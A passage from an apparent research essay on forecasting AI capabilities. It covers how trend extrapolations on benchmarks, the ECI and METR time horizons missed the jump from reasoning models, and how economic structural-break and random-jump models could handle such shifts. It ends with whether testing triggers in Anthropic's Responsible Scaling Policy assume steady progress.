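The results are the best scores anyone had reported, so the fair comparison for the first two tests is with the higher forecast. That forecast was 0.5 log-odds units too high on SWE-bench Verified and 0.9 too low on Cybench. RE-Bench has no natural maximum, but the researchers assumed a ceiling of 1.67. The forecast was 44% of that ceiling and the result was 68%, so the forecast was 1.0 log-odds unit too low.

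Since the method assumes steady growth in log-odds, these errors can be converted into time. The higher Cybench forecast was 66% for January 2026 and 90% for that December, a rise of about 0.14 log-odds units a month. At that rate, the actual score arrived about six months early. By the same calculation, the RE-Bench score arrived about 17 months early and the SWE-bench Verified score about three months late. These figures are rough because the researchers rounded their dates and calculated some of them from resampled data.

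Elicitation could explain the whole error on Cybench. Few people had yet tried to improve scores on that test, whereas on SWE-bench Verified the best public scaffold had added 1.2 log-odds units to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Adding the same improvement to the simple-scaffold forecast for Cybench gives

ln(0.55 / 0.45) + 1.2 ≈ 1.4

or about 80%, close to the actual 82%. But agentic training would have had a similar effect, because it teaches a model to do some of what a good scaffold does, and OpenAI's hacking scores had risen steeply as it spread. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run a leading model from late 2025 in the original simple scaffold. A score near 55% would favour elicitation, and a much higher one would favour training.

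There are two likely reasons why the SWE-bench forecast was too high. First, the fitted S-curve levels off at 100%, but Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. Second, the higher forecast combined results from simple and highly tuned scaffolds. If the tuned results came mostly from newer models, some of the benefit of better scaffolds would have appeared in the fit as progress over time. The implied growth rates are consistent with this, at about 0.15 units a month for the higher forecast and 0.08 for the lower one.

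The choice of tasks does not explain the error on RE-Bench. The result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems, but the average would still be 0.81 with scores of zero on the other two. METR had put little effort into elicitation for the original scores, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell within that interval, but a range of almost eight years is little help in deciding when safeguards must be ready.

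### An extrapolation from September 2024

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast five months after o1-preview appeared. Ho and colleagues ran a stricter test by fitting a straight line to their combined capability scores up to the start of September 2024, a cutoff they deliberately chose as the worst moment for such a forecast. Every model that later set a record was a reasoning model, and the line slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

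The size of the shortfall depends on how far back the fitted data go. Epoch AI lists five models that set records on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A least-squares line through them rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches about 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's estimate of the older pace, which also covers models from 2021 and 2022, is 8.3 points a year. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, that rate gives 139 for the same month. The first forecast is 19 points too low, or about 16 months of progress at the newer pace of 14 points a year, and the second is 11 points too low, or about 9 months.

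METR's original trend lagged behind the results by a similar amount, about eight months. GPT-4's horizon on the original tasks was 5.4 minutes in March 2023. Doubling it every seven months gives about 2 hours 10 minutes for November 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. The data behind the seven-month figure already included some reasoning models, so the forecast did not entirely predate the change in training methods.

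### How soon a forecaster could detect the change

A forecaster who fails to predict a break can still limit the damage by noticing it early. Ho and colleagues tested early detection by simulating models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster. They generated benchmark scores for these models and fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the new slope to the old one passed a set threshold.

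With moderate noise, a doubling of the growth rate was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated trend did not change at all, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If p is the chance of a real acceleration before looking at the data, q the chance of detecting one and f the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

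pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)

If 20% of cases were real and the method detected 90% of them, a false-alarm rate of 38% would mean that only 37% of alarms were real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide when to investigate further.

The simulations were easier than the real case in one respect, because the artificial trend changed slope without a jump, which is the kind of break the method is designed to detect. Reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. Only two of them, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, set an ECI record before the end of 2024, which is too few to separate the two effects.

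Applied to real data up to late 2025, the method estimated that growth had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below the researchers' threshold of 2. A forecaster who applied that threshold strictly would still have reported no acceleration more than a year after o1-preview's release.

### The argument from a compute limit

Once the acceleration was visible, several analysts argued that it would not last. Epoch AI based its 2025 argument on compute. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and had apparently used ten times as much compute for its reasoning training. Growth at that rate is possible only while reasoning training uses a small part of a developer's compute. Once reasoning training is as large as the largest training runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year.

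The date depends on the starting point. If the largest runs use 10^G times as much compute as reasoning training, and reasoning compute grows tenfold every m months, it catches up after

T = G / (1/m − 0.05)

months. The 0.05 is the monthly growth of the largest runs, in factors of ten. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations for the reasoning stage of DeepSeek's R1, while the largest runs exceeded 10²⁶. That is a gap of about 170 times, and Epoch AI also considered gaps of up to 1,000 times.

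| Time for reasoning compute to grow tenfold | Wait if the gap is 170 times | Wait if the gap is 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 5 months | 15 months | 20 months |

Counting from the release of o3 in April 2025, the limit would arrive between December 2025 and December 2026.

OpenAI's published charts suggest that accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of reasoning compute. If growth in that compute slowed from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, it would drop from three factors of ten a year to 0.6. The yearly gain in accuracy from reasoning compute would then fall by 80%, if nothing else improved.

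Epoch AI predicted that growth in reasoning compute would slow, but said only that progress in capability might slow too. Developers had published little about their reasoning compute, and it is hard to infer from good scores. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, although its reinforcement learning stage used less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. A shortage of suitable problems could stop growth in reasoning compute sooner, while better data and algorithms could keep capability progress fast after compute growth slowed.

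*METR Time Horizons* used a similar argument in February 2026 to predict a slowdown, with the time horizon's doubling time returning from three and a half months to seven by 2027. Two years of the faster doubling produce about 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so even after the slowdown, horizons would remain about ten times as long as under the old trend, a lead of two years.

### A forecast of a plateau

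Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, predicted a sharper change. They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and first fitted a single S-curve:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. According to the fit, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and would slow from then on.

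An S-curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, and the fitted curve does so in June 2025, so the horizon could never exceed twice its fitted value for that month. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August, its June value must be lower than that and its ceiling below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which METR published on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the paper.

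Their second model separates base ability from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) each follow an S-curve, and the term with r applies only to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues multiply b by r because reasoning training works only on a strong base model. They estimated that base ability grew fastest in November 2024 and that reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

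They also proved that a product of S-curves whose midpoints are spread out over time grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly as successive curves level off, and stops growing once the last one has leveled off. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of methods that each leveled off as the next took over. If so, further growth depends on another breakthrough, and past scores can't show whether one will come.

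The fitted dates are much less secure than this general point. METR rejects S-curves for its data because tiny changes in the early part of the curve lead to wildly different ceilings. The reason is visible in the equation. Well before the midpoint, σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, so

h ≈ γe^(δ₂) · e^(δ₁d)

Doubling the ceiling γ and lowering δ₂ by ln 2 leaves this unchanged. The early data therefore fit ceilings of ten and twenty hours equally well, and each doubling of the ceiling only delays the midpoint by one doubling time.

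The single S-curve had the smallest average squared error on past horizons, at 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential curve. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so a given percentage error counted the same at any length. The comparison measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most weight. Overestimating a one-minute horizon fivefold adds 16 to the total squared error, while missing a two-hour horizon by a quarter adds 900. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they measured fit only on the data they had used for fitting. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

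### Time horizons and index scores in 2026

The time horizons published in the first half of 2026 were longer than either the exponential trend or the two-part model suggested. Part of the difference comes from METR's new tasks. METR found that the revised suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to about three and a half hours. Doubling this every seven months gives about 6.4 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes 6.4 hours.

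The next result fits the old pace less well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests an estimate near or above that limit. The same calculation gives only about eight hours for April. From spring onwards, METR had too few long tasks to determine whether growth had slowed, although the horizon could still show that models were very capable.

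Horizons at 80% success stay within the reliable range for longer because they involve shorter tasks. In February 2026, a reader of *METR Time Horizons* commented that growth at 80% had returned to its old slope after o3. That would support the compute argument, since it suggests a burst of progress followed by a slower pace. But by May, Mythos alone had raised the best 80% horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.1 hours. One model can't establish a new growth rate, but the apparent slowdown had not kept horizons low for long.

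The fitted doubling time for models since 2023 barely changed. METR put it at 131 days in January, and the writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's data to April 2026, gives 129. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because a few months of new models hardly affect a line fitted to more than three years of data.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Doublings of the time horizon therefore don't all represent the same gain in ability, and going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easy range between GPT-4 and the early reasoning models, so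 some of the rapid growth in that period may come from the choice of tasks. Growth at the same rate since then would represent faster progress in ability, which makes a slowdown by 2026 look less likely.

The ECI gives a clearer test because it does not depend on METR's longest tasks. The record score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 155.1 in December 2025, or 14.8 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rate of 15.0 points a year since December. If growth had slowed in December to the non-reasoning models' pace of 6 points a year, the June record would have been about 158. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the June record, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The December score is also uncertain, so the data don't rule out a mild slowdown, but a return to 6 points a year is unlikely.

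Evidence from later in the year supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Infobae reports that after investigating at Anthropic, METR saw no major limit from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this. Anthropic's progress had also sped up without faster growth in compute, so capability could keep rising quickly even if reasoning compute had reached its limit. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because developers don't publish the figures.

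These results count against a slowdown early in 2026, but they don't settle all of the forecasts. If the gap in Epoch AI's argument was 1,000-fold and compute grew tenfold every five months, the limit would take effect only at the end of 2026. In *METR Time Horizons*, a full return to the old rate could take until 2027. The two-part model of Ge and colleagues departs from exponential growth only after July 2026, later than the ECI records used here. Progress may also be slowing on messy work that benchmarks miss, as the internal OpenAI data cited by Naam suggest.

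### A recent forecast that failed within months

Forecasts made after reasoning models arrived can fail just as quickly. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028 more than a year early, and the central range includes the estimate for 2030. The measurement is uncertain because Astra solved almost all the tasks, but UK AISI separately estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics. Astra's gains were especially clear on puzzles and other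 tasks that need several steps in sequence. It may have had a new kind of training, or this ability may have grown faster than the earlier models suggested, and the seven years of data showed no sign of either.

### Why a close fit says little about the next break

Several of these forecasts were based on very close fits to past data. METR's exponential curve accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the straight lines that Pimpale and colleagues used to predict ratings accounted for more than 91%. The single S-curve had the smallest error on past horizons, but a model released five days after the last one in its data was already above the curve's likely ceiling.

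The reason is that past errors measure only the scatter around the old trend. If a new method adds a jump J and raises the growth rate by d, the forecast error w years later is

J + dw + scatter

and data from before the break contain no information about J or d. On the ECI, reasoning models brought a jump of about 4.7 points and an increase in slope of about 7.8 points a year. A forecast from the older line would therefore be about 12 points too low after one year and 20 after two. The usual scatter is much smaller, since Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval extends only about 4 points either side of its current trend.

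A close fit is more useful for noticing a break than for predicting one. If the older trend had the same scatter, a jump of 4.7 points would have immediately put the first reasoning models just outside its interval. A change in slope alone would have taken about six months to push models outside the interval, and the old forecast would have looked accurate until then.

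## Building the chance of a new training method into a trend model

Economists have studied breaks in trends for much longer than AI forecasters have. A model of the economy can fit decades of data and then fail within months of a new law or an oil shock. Economists' research covers which changes harm forecasts most, how much old data to keep after a break, and how to include the chance of further breaks in a forecast.

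### Why shifts in level do the most damage

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) define forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data. A volatile series produces poor forecasts but not necessarily forecast failure, because the model's past errors were also large. They attribute most large failures to "location shifts", lasting changes in the average around which a series moves. A level shift in AI scores has a similar effect on a trend line.

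They illustrate this with two simulated economic series, each of which depends on the previous values of both. When they changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 times the typical random error but kept the long-run averages the same, the series looked almost unchanged. The series changed drastically when they moved the long-run averages by only three times the typical error.

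In 1984 British banks introduced interest-bearing current accounts, which made people more willing to hold money in them. Economists had a model of money holdings that had been stable for almost a decade, but it left out the interest paid on these accounts. From mid-1985 the model repeatedly forecast that inflation-adjusted holdings would fall, when they were in fact rising at their fastest rate on record. In late 2024, equations that predicted AI scores from pretraining compute alone similarly left out a new input.

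Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources of forecast error, including inaccurate data and poorly estimated coefficients. They conclude from theory, simulations and past forecasts that shifts in intercepts and linear trends harm forecasts most. They also warn against fitting a straight line to data over time, the method behind most AI capability trends. After the series jumps, such a line continues as if the jump hadn't happened.

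A common repair, called intercept correction, adds the model's recent error to all its later forecasts. On the ECI, the jump from reasoning models (4.7 points) and the extra growth (7.8 points a year) put the old line about 8.6 points too low after six months. Adding 8.6 points to every later forecast would have cut the error a year later from 16.4 points to 7.8. The correction removes the jump but not the continuing effect of the steeper slope. It also carries any measurement error in the latest scores into every later forecast, which is a serious problem for time horizons. In the money example, Clements and Hendry reduced this problem by averaging the last two errors.

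Methods that adapt quickly can predict distant dates poorly. Clements and Hendry cite a comparison of forecasts for Norway. Over a single period of 12 quarters, the central bank's model was the most accurate, and a method that assumed growth would stay at its latest rate was the least accurate. When the researchers split the period into three and made new forecasts for each part, the method that had been least accurate did best. Since dangerous capability thresholds may be years away, forecasters need a sound estimate of long-run growth as well as frequent updates.

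Many economic series tend to return to a long-run relationship, whereas AI scores keep rising, so the ranking of forecasting methods for economic series may not hold for AI scores. The warning about jumps still applies, because a fixed trend line stays wrong after a jump in either kind of series.

### How much old data to keep

Forecasters first have to find any breaks in the trend. In *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, Bai and Perron (1995) consider every way of dividing a series into a given number of segments, fit an equation to each segment, and keep the division with the smallest total squared error. They then test whether adding one more break improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Their method can also hold some coefficients constant while others change, so an analyst could let the level of an AI trend jump while using all the data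 to estimate a single slope.

The method needs enough observations around each break, and AI trends have few. Epoch AI fitted its bend to only 17 record scores. If every segment had to contain at least ten scores, even one break would require at least 20.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break can improve a forecast. The older data bias the estimated growth rate towards its old value, but they also make the estimate less noisy when there are few observations from after the break.

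A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose a forecaster estimates growth by averaging n quarters from after the break and k quarters from before it. Let δ be the change in quarterly growth and s the standard deviation of random variation in one quarter's growth. The expected squared error of the estimate is

(k / (n + k))² δ² + s² / (n + k)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Comparing this with s²/n, the error from new data alone, shows that the old quarters help when

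δ² < s² (1/k + 1/n)

The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimate of annual growth, assuming that growth rose from 6 to 14 points a year (so δ is 2 points a quarter) and that s is 3 points.

| Quarters since the break | New data only | Plus the last 2 old quarters | Plus the last 8 old quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 points | 7.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 4 | 6.0 points | 5.6 points | 6.4 points |
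| 8 | 4.2 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |

Six months after the break, adding even two years of data from before it improves the estimate. A year after the break, adding those two years makes the estimate worse, because it lowers the expected estimate from 14 points a year to 8.7. The calculation assumes that random variation is independent from quarter to quarter and accumulates in the score. If scores instead scatter around a steady line, the new slope becomes clear sooner and the old data become less useful faster.

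In practice nobody knows δ or the exact date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated series, running each experiment 5,000 times. For one small break, the best practical methods averaged forecasts from windows of different lengths without dating the break. For larger breaks, it was usually better to estimate the date first, but that estimate was often poor when the break came late. When large breaks came after observation 75 of 100, the estimated date was observation 62 on average. AI forecasters face the same difficulty when they try to date a recent change in training.

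METR's doubling times are 196, 131 and 89 days for windows that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. At these rates, the time horizon would take about 34, 23 or 16 months to grow from one hour to 40 hours. Averaging the growth rates from the three windows equally gives a doubling time of 125 days and a wait of 22 months. The newest models appear in all three windows, so this average gives them the most weight while still including the older ones.

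Hendry and Clements suggest that averaging different models also helps because a shift affects each model differently, so their biases can partly cancel. Averaging can't protect a forecast from a future break that none of the models includes. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no new break occurs during the forecast period. They note that if one might occur, the best forecast has to consider the distribution from which the new coefficients will come.

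### A trend with random jumps

A trend model can include future breaks by letting the series switch between regimes. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated US output as switching at random between positive and negative growth. The forecaster can't observe the current regime and has to infer it from the data. Hamilton estimated that a typical recession permanently lowered the level of output by 3%.

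A trend model of AI capabilities could similarly switch between fast and slow growth. If it assigns an 80% chance to growth of 14 points next year and a 20% chance to growth of 6, expected growth is 12.4 points. Recessions recur, so an economist can learn from several examples. But AI developers rarely return to an old training method, and the next method may bring a growth rate that no forecaster has seen.

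A trend with random jumps requires less detail about the new regime. Let b be ordinary growth per year, r the average number of new training methods per year and J the average amount each adds to the score. If t is the number of years ahead, the expected score is

y₀ + (b + rJ)t

so expected growth is b + rJ. The actual path is uneven, with no jumps in some periods and several in others.

In this example, a threshold is 48 months of progress away at the current pace, so b is 12 months of progress a year. The pace is uncertain and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20%, or 2.4 months of progress a year. New methods arrive independently at an average rate of one every four years (r = 0.25), and each immediately adds 10 months of progress (J = 10). This is close to the initial gain from reasoning training, measured against the older trend. Ordinary growth stays the same after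 each jump and never slows, and the scores contain no measurement error.

The probability of crossing within t years is

P(t) = Σₙ [e^(−rt) (rt)ⁿ / n!] · Φ((b − (D − nJ)/t) / s)

The part in square brackets is the probability of exactly n jumps. D is the distance to the threshold, here 48, and s is now the standard deviation of the annual pace, 2.4. After n jumps, the remaining distance is D − nJ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that ordinary growth covers that distance in time.

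| Forecast | Date with 10% chance of earlier crossing | Median crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 38 months | 48 months |
| Average effect of jumps added to the slope | 33 months | 40 months |
| Random jumps | 29 months | 41 months |

Adding random jumps to the model brings the median forward by seven months and the early date by nine. Raising the slope to b + rJ instead, or 14.5 months of progress a year, gives almost the same median. But it puts the early date four months too late, because it leaves out the chance that two or more new methods arrive soon. The early date matters most to anyone who must have safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold.

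A new method may also change the slope. If each one adds d to annual growth as well as an immediate jump, the expected score becomes

y₀ + (b + rJ)t + rdt²/2

The last term grows with the square of time because earlier shifts have longer to take effect. The ECI estimates for reasoning models are 4.7 points for J and 7.8 points a year for d. With these values, slope changes contribute more than jumps after about 14 months. At an average of one shift every four years, the jumps add an expected 4.7 points over four years and the slope changes add 15.6.

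This suggests that a model with only jumps could place distant crossing dates much too late. But the estimate of d comes from a single shift, and part of the faster growth may be temporary. Forecasters should therefore treat lasting slope changes as a separate scenario rather than assume that every new method will cause one.

### Whether the trend already includes the jumps

The main objection to this model is that it can count the same progress twice. A trend fitted over many years, across several changes in training, already includes their average effect, so its slope estimates b + rJ rather than b alone. In the example, the long trend would rise by 14.5 months of progress a year. Adding the expected jumps again would raise this to 17 and shorten the wait at the average pace from 40 months to 34.

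The objection is correct about the average effect when the trend is long. METR's trend since 2019, for instance, already covers larger pretraining, human feedback, tools and the first reasoning models, so a forecaster who uses it should subtract rJ from the slope before simulating jumps. The median then barely changes, but the early date moves from 33 months to 29, because the fitted line includes the average effect of past shifts but not how irregularly they arrived.

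It applies much less to a trend fitted within a single training paradigm. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts with the first reasoning model, so its slope excludes the jump that came with those models. A forecaster who extends that line without adding jumps assumes that no comparable method will appear before the crossing date. Even this trend may include part of a later shift, since agentic training spread during 2025.

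If each method eventually levels off, as in the model of Ge and colleagues, developers would need new methods just to maintain the trend. Adding jumps to a constant b would then make the predicted crossing date too early, because it would include the next method's gains but not the current method's slowdown. A cautious forecaster could run the model both with a constant b and with a b that falls over time.

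### How little the past reveals about the next jump

Another objection is that nobody can estimate r or J from a handful of shifts. Suppose a forecaster counts human feedback in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024 as the only two shifts in about eight years. If shifts arrive at random, the 90% interval for r runs from about 0.04 to 0.8 a year, or from one shift every 23 years to four every five years. Counting tools and agentic training as separate shifts would double the number of shifts but reduce the average jump.

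J is also likely to be biased upwards, because people remember training methods that produced large gains more readily than those that produced small ones. Forecasters can reduce this bias by deciding in advance what counts as a shift, such as any method that brings the trend forward by at least six months.

The table shows how much these uncertainties matter, with all the other assumptions in the example unchanged.

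| Average time between shifts | Progress added by each | Date with 10% chance of earlier crossing | Median crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 months | 36 months | 46 months |
| 4 years | 5 months | 34 months | 44 months |
| 4 years | 10 months | 29 months | 41 months |
| 4 years | 20 months | 22 months | 36 months |
| 15 months | 10 months | 19 months | 30 months |

The 5-month row is roughly what reasoning training's 4.7-point jump would be worth at today's faster rate of progress.

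The early date ranges from 19 to 36 months, so the objection rules out precision. It does not justify leaving jumps out, which would set r to zero even though at least one large shift has occurred. Every row gives earlier dates than the forecast without jumps. Forecasters could reasonably average over a range of values for r and J and publish the results for each. If safeguards take 24 months to prepare, for example, the table shows that the decision to start now depends on whether large or frequent shifts are plausible.

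### Alternatives to the jump model

A more detailed model could give pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separate effects:

y = a + c₁ log P + c₂ log R + c₃ log I

P, R and I are the amounts of each kind of compute. Such a trend model could predict a slowdown if developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning quickly. It could also distinguish a better AI model from one that had more time to answer. But a forecaster would still have to predict each input, and developers publish little about R or I.

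The three inputs have also grown together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Clements and Hendry point out that this kind of uncertainty can produce poor forecasts when the inputs stop moving together. The equation also treats the effects as independent, although in the chess experiments, reinforcement learning worked better after more pretraining. And it has no term for an input that nobody has discovered yet, so it can't replace the jump model.

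A more practical approach is to fit separate trends for tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. A forecaster could use a fast trend for the checkable parts of a cyberattack and a slower one for laboratory advice. If a threshold requires both kinds of skill, a model reaches it at the later of the two crossing dates.

But this leaves less data for each trend. With half as many equally reliable scores over the same period, the standard error of a slope rises by about 40%. Hard-to-check tasks also may not always improve slowly, because a method that made it possible to train on them could bring their largest jump yet.

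Widening the forecast intervals equally on both sides instead would misrepresent a break, as Clements and Hendry explain. A distribution with "fat tails" allows for large surprises in either direction, but after one of these the next observation will probably be close to the old average again, whereas after a location shift the series stays at its new level.

In the worked example, a forecaster could move the early date to 29 months without any jumps by raising the uncertainty about growth from 20% to 51%. But the late date, which has a 10% chance of passing before the crossing, would then move from 65 months to 139. With random jumps, it instead moves earlier, to 56 months. There may be good reasons to allow for a long delay, such as limits on compute, but forecasters should model them separately. Otherwise, allowing for a discovery that could speed up progress also makes a long delay look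 more likely.

Having rules for refitting the trend limits the damage after a surprise. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They argue for these triggers on general grounds and do not test them against past breaks in the trend.

A trigger based on test scores needs protection against false alarms. Hendry and Clements warn that anyone who keeps running an ordinary test for a break will eventually find one by chance. Suppose each new record has a 5% chance of exceeding its forecast interval when the trend has not changed. If the records are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the next 12 will do so. Requiring two such records in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to less than 3% but delays the response. The true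 rates could be higher because record scores often share benchmarks and measurement errors.

The best practical choice is probably to combine random jumps, separate task trends and a refitting rule. Random jumps improve the early part of a forecast, separate task trends help match it to a particular threshold, and a refitting rule corrects it after a break. When the rule is triggered, the forecaster can correct the level first and change the slope more gradually as new scores arrive. No one has yet fairly tested any of this on AI data with several breaks, so the case for it rests mainly on theory and experience from economics.

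### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters increasingly use language models, which adds another source of error. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models make worse forecasts when fast growth may suddenly end.

They tested up to 30 models, with ECI scores from 114 to 155. Each model gave five points of a probability distribution, from a low value with a 10% chance of being too high to a high value with a 10% chance of being too low. The researchers scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score:

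CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, and y is the actual outcome. The indicator 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and placing a lot of probability far above the outcome raises the score sharply.

In one experiment, the models were given the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics, during which infections grew exponentially before an intervention reduced the spread. The rank correlation between a model's ECI score and its accuracy was −0.62, so more capable models generally did worse. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. The problem therefore came from fast growth combined with a break, not from the break alone.

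More capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further. They raised the top of their forecast range but left the bottom almost unchanged. The same pattern appeared in a strategy game and in data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. The measles data are the strongest real-world evidence, because Merrill and colleagues did not choose seasons for their severity. Across 1,339 seasons in individual US states and territories, the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

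A comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that size and later training both contribute to the error. Training the base model to follow instructions increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

Warning the models that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Telling them that the data described COVID-19 reversed the problem there, but telling them that the data described hyperinflation made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

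The study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data for the fact that growth had ended or reversed. Most of the comparisons are also between models that differ in many ways besides capability. The researchers set reasoning models to their minimum effort in the tests on epidemics and historical data, but more reasoning did not appear to solve the problem, since the result in the strategy game was stronger among models using their normal reasoning.

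None of the series measured AI progress, but METR's time horizon has the same exponential shape. If its growth slowed suddenly, a capable language model might forecast a date for crossing a threshold that was much too early. Forecasters made the opposite error when they missed reasoning training, so a language model that extends trends aggressively is not a substitute for modelling new methods. The result for straight-line growth suggests that it may help to ask for forecasts of the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon instead, but Merrill and colleagues did not test this.

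The choice of scoring rule could hide the problem. When the researchers used the Brier score on yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, more capable models did better. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.45, but it was −0.42 for the long-range forecasts scored by CRPS. A language model could therefore do well on questions about whether AI will cross a threshold by 2028 and still give a badly wrong range for how far capability will have risen by then.

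## Testing schedules and compute limits that rely on a steady trend

Forecasters can refit a trend whenever new scores arrive, but company policies and laws change more slowly, and several depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves. Some set how long a developer may wait between tests for dangerous capabilities. Others use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

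Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to its models' abilities. Under version 1.0, from September 2023, Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms. Version 2.0, from October 2024, still required full testing after a fourfold increase, but the other trigger became six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

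The schedule was meant to leave a margin. In 2023 Anthropic aimed to set its warning level about sixfold in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that a model couldn't go from a clean test to a dangerous ability within one fourfold step. Version 2.0 also contains an estimate that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

log 4 / log 35 ≈ 0.39 years

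or just under five months, and a sixfold increase takes about six. The compute trigger, the calendar trigger and the margin therefore fitted together as long as progress kept its usual pace.

Reasoning training had a compute-equivalent gain of about ten on some tests, which is larger than both the trigger and the margin. If Anthropic's measure of effective compute had captured such a gain in full, the fourfold rule would have required new tests immediately. But Anthropic based the measure on scaling trends, and a new training method can change how scores relate to compute. In a footnote to version 2.0, the company explained that it counted fine-tuning improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The six-month limit was therefore the only trigger certain to lead to new tests after a change in training method, and it was safe only if six months of such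 improvements added up to less than the margin.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced these triggers with Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's important models, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must also update its discussion of the risks when it releases a much more capable model. This is more flexible than a fixed multiple of compute, but it still depends partly on the calendar. The August 2026 report covered models that existed on 15 July. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October.

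### Early warnings and precautionary ratings

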